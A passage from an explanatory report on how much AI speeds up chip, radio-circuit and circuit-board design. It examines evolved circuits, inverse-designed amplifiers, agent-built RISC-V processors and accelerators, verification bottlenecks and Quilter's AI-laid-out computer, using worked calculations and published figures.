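saving on the die = share of the die that the block fills × saving in the block.

If a matrix unit fills 40% of a die, using AI to make the unit 10% smaller frees 4% of the die. Likewise, if one type of multiplier fills 20% of the matrix unit, making that multiplier 15% smaller shrinks the unit by only 3%. OpenAI's models therefore had to improve many circuits to shrink the unit by 10%. If one type of adder filled 1% of a die, making it 25% smaller would free only 0.25% of the die. Standard cells make up all the logic, so making them just 2% smaller could free more area than the smaller adders would.

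OpenAI has not published how much of Jalapeño's die each unit fills. In the example, the matrix unit shrinks from 40% of the die to 36%. Shan and colleagues report that the main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the freed 4% would be roughly 34 square millimetres. Designers can't make a die of that size bigger to fit in more circuits, but they can use the freed space. The original 40% has room for 40 ÷ 36 = 1.11 times as much matrix hardware. OpenAI says it used AI's savings to fit more computing power into the chip.

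Adding 11% more matrix hardware speeds up only the part of a task spent on matrix calculations. When a language model writes an answer one token at a time, the chip often waits for data from memory. If it spends half its time on matrix calculations and half waiting for memory, the extra hardware makes the whole task about 5% faster. OpenAI's benchmarks of Jalapeño against Nvidia's chips can't isolate the effect of the extra matrix hardware, because the chips also differ in architecture and memory.

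Software can bring larger gains on the same silicon. OpenAI used AI to rewrite some of the programs that run on the Jalapeño chip. When OpenAI tested them on the chip itself, the new versions ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. Shan and colleagues report that the chip's second version delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first, but they do not say how much AI contributed to that gain.

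A new process improves much more of the chip at once. TSMC's step from N3E to N2P makes each logic block about 17% smaller. If logic fills 60% of the die, this frees about 10% of the die, compared with 4% in the AI-designed matrix unit example. The new process also cuts power by about a third at the same speed. None of the companies has reported an AI saving that large for a whole chip against a well-optimised design.

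## Evolved circuits and AI-designed radio chips

On production chips, AI has mostly improved familiar kinds of circuit. It could improve chips much more without a new fabrication process if engineers have overlooked whole kinds of circuit. Researchers have searched for such circuits since the 1990s and have found some very strange ones, but it has been harder to find ones that work on every chip a factory makes and at every temperature the device will operate at.

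### Thompson's tone detector

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit directly on a chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The chip was an FPGA, a type whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture, and the search used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logic function on signals from its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set each cell's function and where it sent its output. That allows 2^1800 configurations, or about 10^542.

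The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have timed each wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone takes more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells couldn't do this task.

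The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string into the FPGA, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × |k1 × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k2 × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|,

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random mutations each.

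Small measurement effects at first gave slightly higher scores to useless circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson then set k1 and k2 to make copying score zero. In earlier attempts, the search had failed because he measured only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, which didn't reward very small improvements.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
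|---|---|
| Start | 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct for both tones |

The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

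### Cells connected to nothing

Thompson held the cells' outputs constant to find out which ones affected the circuit's performance. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no path through the wiring to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

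Engineers deliberately exclude such effects. A logic gate is a small amplifier, and digital designers keep it fully on or fully off so that every copy behaves alike. The search did not have to follow this rule, and partway through it produced waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

The finished circuit worked perfectly at the temperatures the chip had experienced during the search, a range of about 10 °C centred on 31 °C. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output flickered for one of the tones.

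Thompson tested the best circuit in a different region of the same chip, where it lost about 7% of its score. Another of the final 50 circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a further 100 generations, about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. His paper only raises the possibility that the circuit would fail on another chip, though popular retellings often describe such a failure. To evolve a circuit that would work anywhere, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was hopeful but not certain that this would succeed.

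The experiment shows that a search will exploit anything that raises its score. Thompson scored the circuits on one piece of silicon, so the search could use properties of that piece that no designer could have modelled. This also makes the circuit's small size hard to interpret. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but he had no human design to compare with his circuit, and an engineer would normally just add a clock. The circuit may be small partly because it lacks the safety margin that lets a design work on every chip.

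### Koza's reinvented patents

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tested his circuits in simulation, so they did not depend on a single chip. His method, genetic programming, evolves small programs instead of strings of bits. Each program builds an analogue circuit from a simple starting circuit, with instructions such as "turn this wire into a capacitor" or "add a parallel branch". A standard circuit simulator then calculates how the circuit behaves, and the program's score is the sum of the circuit's deviations from the target. For one filter, the target was to pass signals below 1,000 Hz and block those above 2,000 Hz. The search chose the components, their values and the connections between them.

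One of the resulting filters was a ladder of coils and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. Koza and his colleagues called a result like this "human-competitive". A result qualified if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching or improving on a patented invention, equaling a finding that a peer-reviewed journal had once accepted as new, or competing well against people in a regulated contest. By 2003, they counted 36 human-competitive results in circuits and other fields. Of these, 21 matched a patented invention, and they considered two others patentable.

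By this criterion, though, an AI result may only have to match an invention that was new in its own time. A program that reinvents a filter from 1917 qualifies, but it gives today's engineers nothing new. Six of the patents dated from after 2000, and matching those is a harder test. The results are good evidence that search can invent circuits without a template, but weak evidence that it improves on current practice.

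### An antenna for NASA

The best-known evolved design to reach real use was an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006 to study the Earth's magnetic field. The wire antenna resembled a misshapen paper clip. Jason Lohn and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved it using a program that extended and bent the wire and an antenna simulator that scored each shape.

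A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the same mission, so the team could compare the two. They reported that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to reach a first prototype, while the conventional one took five. In their tests, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, the team changed the scoring function and evolved a new antenna in about a month. The evolved antennas flew on the satellites.

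The antenna worked once manufactured partly because the simulator was accurate and the design tolerated small errors. It operated at wavelengths of about 4 cm, so an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the wire was only a quarter of a percent of the wavelength. Thompson's circuit depended on much smaller effects that were harder to reproduce.

A strange shape does not guarantee a good design, however. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes how a hobbyist named Janne, with almost no experience of antennas, used graphics processors to search for circuit-board antennas. The boards performed roughly as the simulation had predicted, but not impressively, so the weakness probably lay in the search or the way it scored designs. Antennas need to be scored carefully because a score based only on low reflected power would also favor a plain resistor, which radiates almost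 no power.

### Why industry did not follow

Evolved circuits remained rare in industry after these successes, probably partly because testing candidates takes so long. A commercial circuit must work despite variations in process, voltage and temperature. Testing three cases of each takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 simulations per candidate. If one simulation takes a second, a search through a million candidates takes 12 days for a single set of conditions and 10 months for all 27. *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026) notes that most AI methods for high-frequency circuits still design for a single set of conditions or rely on time-consuming simulation of many. It proposes using machine learning to predict the effect of the variations.

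Digital designers also had a better alternative in synthesis software, which by the 1990s could turn RTL code into many thousands of gates. Engineers could then check the result against the code. Evolving a circuit of that size without constraints would have taken far too many tests, and nobody could have explained how the circuit worked or easily revised it when the specification changed.

Analogue designers had less automation to give up, but their methods depend on confidential data about each foundry's process. Infobae's *Científicos del MIT desarrollan un modelo de IA que puede diseñar chips* (2026) describes SLIC, a language model from MIT that is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can train it on private data without sending the data to an outside provider. The model proposes values for a circuit's parameters, runs a simulation and adjusts the values, much as an engineer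 does. In design tests, it performed nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra, which is thousands of times larger, and it also worked on circuit structures it had not seen before. Its task is more modest than Koza's because it adjusts a circuit instead of inventing its structure.

### Radio chips without templates

Radio chips give automated search more untried designs to explore. At the frequencies they use, the shape of the metal matters as much as the transistors, because every bend and gap affects the signal. Engineers usually start from a few standard shapes and adjust their dimensions. *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes the field as dominated by "thumb rules and trial and error techniques" and says there is no reason to think the results are optimal.

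Matching networks show what the metal has to do. A matching network is a piece of patterned metal between an amplifier's transistors and its output. Without one, some of the signal bounces back. For simple resistances, the share of power reflected is

reflected share = ((load − line) ÷ (load + line))².

If a signal on a 50-ohm line reaches a 10-ohm load, (40 ÷ 60)² = 44% of its power is reflected. A matching network makes the load look like the right resistance. This is fairly easy at one frequency but hard over a wide range, because the same piece of metal behaves differently at each frequency. Engineers describe this behaviour with scattering parameters, which give how much of a wave entering at one connection is reflected and how much leaves through each of the others.

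Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts from the scattering parameters it wants and searches for a metal pattern that produces them, an approach called inverse design. A full electromagnetic simulation of every candidate would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict the parameters of almost any flat pattern, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) explains.

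*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applies the same kind of method at a larger scale. It divides a square 27 mm wide into a grid of 15 by 15 pixels, each either metal or empty, which allows 2^225 patterns, or about 5 × 10^67. Each pixel is slightly enlarged so that diagonal neighbours touch. The researchers collected the scattering parameters of about 75,000 patterns, expanded this set to 600,000 examples, and trained a network that makes a prediction in less than a millisecond. A genetic algorithm then varies the patterns and keeps those whose predicted behaviour is closest to the target.

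This search resembles Thompson's, but it scores patterns with a model of the metal instead of on one particular device. The risk is different too, since a search that tries millions of patterns may pick one because the network has overestimated it. A full simulation of the winning pattern can catch such errors before anyone makes the part.

### What the finished amplifiers achieved

The Princeton group tested its method on an amplifier for frequencies of 30 to 100 GHz, which include some 5G bands. The amplifier worked, although its output network looked arbitrary. Its maximum output power was 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts) from 30 to 94 GHz. Its power-added efficiency, the signal power it adds divided by the electrical power it draws, ranged from 16% to 24.7%.

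Liu, Karahan and Sengupta compare this with published designs and report a wider frequency range than any earlier silicon amplifier in this band with a peak efficiency above 20%. They also say it was the first to transmit in three bands at once at several gigabits per second with such performance. The paper on the method won the *IEEE Journal of Solid-State Circuits* 2023 best paper award, according to New India Abroad's *Sengupta-led wireless chip study bags IEEE Award*.

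The record is for frequency range, not for power or efficiency on their own. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarizes Sengupta's 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, claims more broadly that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on "bandwidth, power, and efficiency". Liu, Karahan and Sengupta's narrower claim is safer. The comparison also covers amplifiers from many silicon processes, so it does not isolate the effect of the design method. Princeton used a 90 nm silicon-germanium process, which suits high frequencies but does not depend on the latest transistors.

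Later work has extended the search beyond the shape of the metal. Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, combined inverse design with reinforcement learning and demonstrated amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. In *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, algorithms chose the shape of several metal layers and the size and operating point of the transistors. The finished chips occupied less than 0.08 square millimetres and reached a peak efficiency above 30%, with more than 17.3 dBm of output power.

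The Chalmers group has also built one of its designs, a Doherty amplifier, which uses one transistor for weak signals and adds a second for strong ones. This saves power because radio signals vary in strength. A combiner joins the two transistors' outputs and has other functions, such as impedance matching and correcting the timing of the two signals. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026), a single pixelated pattern performs all of these functions. From 1.9 to 2.5 GHz, the amplifier turned 51 to 63% of its supply power into signal at peak output and 48 to 54% at a quarter of that output.

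### Design time and known failures

Designing one radio chip usually takes months or longer, David Pan of the University of Texas at Austin told Levy (2025) in *Can AI Make Critical Communications Chips Easier to Design?* The neural network makes each search much faster. If a full simulation took one minute, testing a million patterns on one machine would take nearly two years, but a network that took a millisecond per pattern would finish in 17 minutes.

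Generating the training data also takes time. If each simulation took one minute, 75,000 patterns would take 52 days on one machine, or about half a day on a hundred. A team can reuse the trained network for many circuits, but a new fabrication process or a different stack of metal layers may require new data. A fair comparison of design time would therefore include the time spent on data and training, divided among all the circuits designed with the network.

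The Princeton group's conference paper *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* says that training a model to predict accurately can be difficult when the patterns follow no template, but argues that the right modelling approach solves this. The group's early patterns used only one layer of metal, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), whereas a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has algorithms that use several layers, and USC Viterbi credits the extra layers with much of the improvement in his chips' size and performance. Chenna says chip area costs $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre, so a smaller layout can save a lot of money.

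None of these papers reports what share of the computed layouts failed after manufacture, so it is hard to tell whether the published amplifiers are typical or the best of many attempts.

### Where search has the most to gain

Photonic chips, which carry signals as light, show even larger gains. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that Toby Bi of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light and his colleagues made three photonic components up to 500 times smaller than before. As in radio design, engineers usually adjust a proven shape. The researchers gave their algorithm manufacturing limits, such as how sharply a structure could curve, so that factories could make the designs. They also used an unusually thick layer of silicon nitride to reduce light loss, so the gains may not all come from the design method.

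Adders, which people have studied for decades, are at the other extreme. The machine-learning designs of Ma and colleagues used only 2% less area than an adder from 1960. The percentages for radio, photonic and digital circuits measure different things, and researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing. Still, it makes sense that a search helps more where engineers rely on a few templates, leaving many shapes untried, than where they have already explored most of the good designs.

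These gains can be large without any change in fabrication, but fabrication still limits them. A matching network only passes on the power that the transistors supply. If the old network loses 20% of that power, even a perfect one would raise the output by only a quarter, and further gains would need better transistors. A better radio amplifier also does little to speed up AI training, so it adds almost nothing to the feedback loop that Goldie and Mirhoseini hope to build. Photonic components could matter more to that loop, because data centres use them to move data between chips.

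## How much engineering time AI saves on whole chips and boards

A chip that reaches customers a year sooner is valuable even if engineers could have designed every circuit in it themselves. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the usual time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months, the same range Sequoia Capital gives. Several AI systems have produced a whole processor in hours or days, but those processors are far simpler than commercial chips, so comparing the times directly would greatly exaggerate the saving.

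### A processor learned from examples

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built one of the earliest of these processors. They gave their program examples of inputs paired with the outputs the circuit should produce. According to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), the program turned the examples into a complete processor in less than five hours. The processor uses the open RISC-V instruction set, runs Linux and is about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

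The paper compares those five hours with about 5,000 hours of human work on an equivalent processor. That would be a thousandfold saving, but the five hours cover only the program's training and leave out any preparation by people. The paper credits the saving to eliminating manual coding and verification. Eliminating them is safe only if the examples determine what the circuit does in every case. The 5,000 hours also equal about two and a half years of one engineer's work, which is very little for a commercial processor.

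The academy's wider project, QiMeng, aims to automate the design of processors and the basic software that runs on them. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng*, plan to train a language model on chip designs and use it to run one agent for hardware and another for software. They hope the system will eventually improve by learning from its own designs. In 2025, they had built several parts but had not yet joined them. One obstacle is a lack of training data, because public chip-design data amounts to terabytes while general language models can draw on petabytes of text.

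### Twelve hours from specification to layout

Krishna and colleagues work at Verkor, which develops Design Conductor, a system of language-model agents. They gave the agents a 219-word written request for a simple RISC-V processor with a clock speed of 1.6 GHz. The agents also had manuals, open-source layout software and Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator.

The agents took 12 hours, with no further human input, to write the RTL, test it and produce a layout in ASAP7, the academic 7 nm kit. Timing software estimated that the design would run at 1.48 GHz, a little below the target. In simulation, it scored about the same as a 2011 Intel Celeron on CoreMark, a small standard test.

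The agents found errors by running the same program on their processor and on Spike and comparing the results. In one test, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agents converted the simulation record into a table and traced the error back through it. The processor had jumped correctly to a new part of the program but had also executed an instruction that the jump should have skipped. The agents corrected such errors and repeated the tests until the results matched.

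They also laid out several versions of the processor in full. Some lost one clock cycle after a jump and others lost two. The one-cycle version had more logic on its slowest path, but the finished layouts showed that it could still meet the timing target. Engineers rarely have time to lay out every option, so in this case faster design may also have led to a better design.

An independent researcher soon achieved a similar result with far fewer resources. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used Claude Sonnet through a consumer subscription, on a single workstation. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and used $9.80 worth of tokens. The fastest processor reached 1.55 GHz on ASAP7. It lacks the multiplication instructions in Verkor's processor, so the two speeds are not strictly comparable. Still, Hsu's work is good evidence that agents can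 reliably design a simple processor.

### Accelerators for AI models

Simple RISC-V processors are a common exercise, and public examples may have been in the models' training data. Verkor's next test called for a design that would be harder to copy. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, asked for hardware to run TurboQuant, a method from Google for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it generates an answer. They knew of no existing hardware for it.

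The new system worked for about 80 hours, starting from roughly a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. It chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and laid out the design for an FPGA at 125 MHz. The tests ran in simulation and included all 36 layers of a small language model, but with only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few servers to simulate the tens of thousands that a real user might need.

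Verkor's other examples show how much people still contributed. Krishna and colleagues say the system chose very different designs for an encryption circuit on an FPGA and in ASAP7, but they had already warned it in their instructions that the FPGA version would be slow in ASAP7 and told it which part to divide into many short steps. To add a function to an existing network switch, they wrote several pages specifying the buffers, counters and data formats. The system finished the work in about four hours, but engineers had already made many of the design decisions.

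Architect Labs, a start-up, has run an accelerator called Redwood on a real FPGA. Two human architects wrote the specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI system then produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software in less than two weeks. After a change to the specification, the system could check and load a new version in under 48 hours. That speed was possible only because an FPGA is reconfigurable, whereas a similar change to a finished chip would require new masks.

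The company's claim that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, is a projection. On the FPGA, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens per second with a small language model, compared with the Jetson's 28, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*. Architect Labs predicts 49 tokens per second if Samsung makes the design on an 8 nm process. That is almost exactly what Redwood would achieve if its speed rose in proportion to the clock, from the FPGA's 250 MHz to the Jetson's 1,020 MHz:

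12.1 × 1,020 ÷ 250 ≈ 49.

The finished layout might not reach that clock speed, and the memory would have to deliver data four times as fast. The company also predicts that Redwood will use about half as much power as the Jetson, which would make Redwood 3.4 times as efficient. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, industry analyst Jon Peddie writes that the project "remains a prototype and a projection." Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Nvidia plans to release a successor in the first half of 2027 with twice the performance of the current Jetson Orin Nano Super.

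Architect Labs also ran a Qwen model on Redwood and used it to look for improvements to Redwood, which the company calls an early step towards recursive self-improvement. But the model would probably have made much the same suggestions on any other hardware, so the test does not show that a better chip speeds up the design of the next one.

At least one small AI-assisted design has gone to a factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed AI agents that wrote and mathematically verified each layer of a small system, from the application down to the circuit. The design reached tape-out within five weeks, on a shared production run for small designs. Expert teams took years to build earlier verified systems, but those systems were different, so the time saved is uncertain.

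| System | What people provided | Time | Baseline for the time | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences' processor | Examples of inputs and outputs | Under 5 hours | About 5,000 hours of human work | Processor that runs Linux |
| Design Conductor | 219 words, manuals, simulator | 12 hours | Industry's usual 18–36 months | Layout in an academic PDK |
| Hsu's processors | Instructions to a public model | 2 hours 34 minutes for four runs | Verkor's 12 hours | Layouts in 130 nm and academic 7 nm PDKs |
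| Design Conductor 2.0 accelerator | About a page, papers, software version | 80 hours | Industry's usual 18–36 months | FPGA layout, tested in simulation |
| Redwood | Two architects' specification | Under 2 weeks | No equivalent human project | Working FPGA version |

Only the Chinese processor has a baseline for the same design, and even there the two times measure different things. Krishna and colleagues say that human review was the main bottleneck, but they do not report how many hours people spent writing instructions and reviewing results.

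### Why a simple core is far from a commercial chip

Verkor's processor has an area of 2,809 square micrometres without its caches, so about 290,000 would fit on an Nvidia H100. A commercial processor also needs caches, memory controllers, links to other chips, power management, and circuits that help the factory find defective chips. Verkor's tests used a software model of the caches, so Verkor still had to engineer real ones.

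A layout in an academic PDK also avoids much of the final checking. A factory's transistors vary from chip to chip, and their speed changes with temperature and voltage. Verkor's figure of 3.2 GHz for its encryption circuit in ASAP7 assumes typical transistors. If half the chips were slower than typical, a company selling them at that speed would have to discard many, so commercial chips usually have a lower guaranteed speed.

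Code for commercial chips is also much longer. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines. Its test modules average 62 lines, yet the best single AI models tested wrote 31% of them correctly on the first attempt. Every model failed when it had to write a complete design with several levels of modules.

Those models all date from before 2026, and most of the tests didn't let them run and correct their code. Agents that can use design software do much better. Krishna and colleagues say that Design Conductor also fixed errors in a far more complex processor and had no particular trouble with millions of lines of code. They add that it needs guidance from architects who know the type of chip, which is a more serious limit on the time it can save.

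The original 219-word document included a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the agents sometimes produced much slower processors, even though their instructions were also to maximise the CoreMark score. They also made basic mistakes about hardware. In one case, they reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make a circuit faster, as if the lines ran one after another like ordinary software. They eventually corrected this mistake using timing reports, but a company has no such report to show which chip its customers will want in two years.

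### Designing in C++ first

Agents may produce better hardware if they don't write all the RTL themselves. With high-level synthesis (HLS), an engineer or agent writes C++ code, and conventional software turns it into RTL and decides what happens in each clock cycle. Jason Cong's group at UCLA compared the two approaches on AI and robotics tasks in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026). They found that agents did best when they started in C++ and then edited the RTL that the HLS software had generated.

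Circuits designed this way finished their tasks 2.6 times as fast, on average, as circuits that agents wrote directly in RTL. This figure measures the speed of the circuits, not the design time the method saves.

The largest gain came on an object-recognition task in which the circuit removes duplicate boxes drawn around the same object. When the agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write RTL directly, its circuit compared boxes in groups of 32 or 8. In C++, two short instructions made the HLS software build a circuit that handled 256 boxes at a time. This cut clock cycles from 1.86 million to 127,000, but the circuit needed about 22 times as much logic, so the speed gain would be less useful on a chip with little spare area.

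Even this large gain came partly from a weak baseline. After Gemini edited the RTL, its circuit took 0.45 milliseconds, almost 14 times faster than its first attempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol had written a circuit directly in RTL that took 0.30 milliseconds. Without Gemini's result on this task, the average gain would be about 2.3 times instead of 2.6. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance may also have affected the average.

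Editing the generated RTL helped because HLS software can miss simple optimizations. One circuit had to find the larger of q × min and q × max, and the software used two multipliers for each pair. Gemini found that the larger product is q × max when q is positive and q × min when q is negative. The circuit could therefore use the sign of q to choose max or min and then multiply once, which cut the number of multiplier blocks from 64 to 32.

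HLS also narrowed the gap between the two models. On six tasks where both succeeded with both methods, the weaker model achieved 40% of the stronger model's speedup in RTL and 95% with HLS. On three other tasks, Gemini failed to write a working circuit in RTL but succeeded in C++. Conventional software, which contains decades of engineers' knowledge, therefore produced much of the improvement.

### Verification takes half the time

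Verification, or checking that a design works, is the main obstacle to faster chip projects. It takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chips and FPGAs. If AI eliminated all the other work but left verification unchanged, a 24-month project would still take 12 months. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with systems like theirs will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. For that sixfold reduction, those teams would have to speed up verification about as much as design.

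AI agents also spend much of their effort on checking their designs. Design Conductor 2.0 used the most tokens on verification and on meeting timing targets. Testing was most of the work on a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. The system ran 918,000 tests, which covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

The AI demonstrations also had trusted software to supply the correct answers for testing, which many commercial projects lack. Verkor used Spike for its processor and a standard Python library for encryption, and it used an existing program for TurboQuant. For a new kind of chip, somebody must first write this reference software. Yu and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote only about 13% of their Python reference models correctly on the first attempt. If the same AI writes both the reference and the circuit, it may misunderstand the specification the same way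 both times, and the tests will then pass despite the error.

Formal proofs can cover every possible input, but only for the properties that somebody thought to specify. Redwood's tests reached 95% coverage, meaning they exercised 95% of the code and of the situations on a list. A serious error could remain in the other 5% or in a situation missing from the list. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a chip can fail even when every block is correct and every planned test passes, because hardware, software and power management may interact in unexpected ways.

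Such failures seem to be getting more common. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The other teams had to revise the design and make at least one more version before production. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, but Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so those figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. The 2026 participants also included many who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are harder to verify. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, although it warns against blaming any single cause.

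Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the participants use AI beyond trials, most often to find the causes of errors and to write tests, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly into their verification. The survey counts older kinds of machine learning as AI, so it doesn't show how many teams use language-model agents. Participants say AI improves productivity and speeds up debugging, but these gains have not been enough to reverse the fall in first-silicon success.

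A fast design with more errors can easily lose the time it saved. Suppose a project takes 18 months to design and needs two revisions, each of which takes six months to correct and manufacture. The total is 30 months. If AI halves the design time but its errors lead to a third revision, the total is 27 months:

9 + 3 × 6 = 27.

Most of the nine months saved has been lost. Revisions are also expensive. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2 nm process costs more than $30 million. Companies therefore want experienced engineers to review the evidence before tape-out, and faster AI doesn't automatically speed up that review.

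### A computer laid out in less than a week

The evidence of time saved is better for circuit boards, because at least one AI-designed computer exists and works. Quilter, which makes AI software for board layout, used it to recreate a small Linux computer with an NXP processor. The project, called Speedrun, had two boards totaling 843 components and 5,141 pins, according to Quilter's *Design Files*. The software uses reinforcement learning to search for manufacturable layouts that meet physical constraints.

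Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for the same layouts. PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week* gives details for each board. The module is a small board that plugs into the baseboard.

| Board | Hours quoted for manual layout | Hours of human clean-up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 | 12 | 20-fold |
| Processor module | 190 | 26.5 | 7-fold |
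| Both | 428 | 38.5 | 11-fold |

The software ran for 27 hours and completed 98% of the placement, routing and physical checks. People needed 9% of the time quoted for the whole job to finish the remaining 2%, so that was the hardest part. The smaller gain on the processor module suggests that AI saves less time on difficult boards, though two boards are too few to be sure.

Both boards worked when engineers first switched them on. Projects of this kind typically allow for three to five revisions, according to PCD&F. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer Running Under Real Workloads* reports that the memory and storage also worked and that the computer ran demanding programs, which is strong evidence that the layout was sound.

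The elevenfold saving covers only the layout, and its baseline is a quote rather than a measured project. Quilter describes the 38.5 hours as "end-to-end", but PCD&F gives the same figure for clean-up alone. Quilter's *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026) explains that the project also involved preparing the schematic, testing the boards and writing the firmware. Because the team was recreating an existing computer, it could start with parts known to work together. A new product would need more work before layout could begin.

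If layout takes 428 hours of a 1,000-hour board project, reducing it to 38.5 hours cuts the total by 39%, to about 610 hours. Quilter has released the files from before the software ran, after it finished and after the human clean-up, so other engineers can see what people had to correct.

### What limits circuit boards

Fabrication rarely limits how good a circuit board can be, because a designer who runs out of room can often add a layer or make the board slightly larger. Boards for processors with very closely spaced pins are an exception, because they need finer tracks and holes that fewer factories can make.

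Choosing components often matters more than laying them out. An engineer must find parts that have the right electrical properties, fit in the case, stay cool enough and will remain available for years. Layout software normally works from a fixed parts list, and even a perfect layout can't compensate for a power supply that is too weak for the processor.

Fast signals add another constraint. On a typical board, a signal travels about 150 millimetres per nanosecond. If a memory chip sends three billion bits per second over each track, each bit lasts a third of a nanosecond. A track that is 10 millimetres longer than its neighbours delays its signal by

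10 ÷ 150 = 0.067 nanoseconds,

or a fifth of the time available for one bit. The processor may then read the wrong value, although every connection is correct and the board meets all the factory's spacing rules. Designers match the lengths of such tracks, often by adding bends, and simulate the signals to check for reflections and interference. An AI layout program has to include these effects in its score or leave them for an engineer to correct.

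Manufacturing time matters mostly when a board needs several versions. At 40 hours a week, the 238 hours quoted for the baseboard are about six weeks of work. If correcting, making and testing a new version takes three weeks, four revisions take 12 weeks. Software that reliably produced boards that worked the first time could therefore save more calendar time by avoiding revisions than by speeding up the layout. To show that Quilter's software can do this, the company or its customers would need to publish first-time success rates that cover many new boards, including those that failed.

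## How much of chip progress comes from fabrication and how much from design

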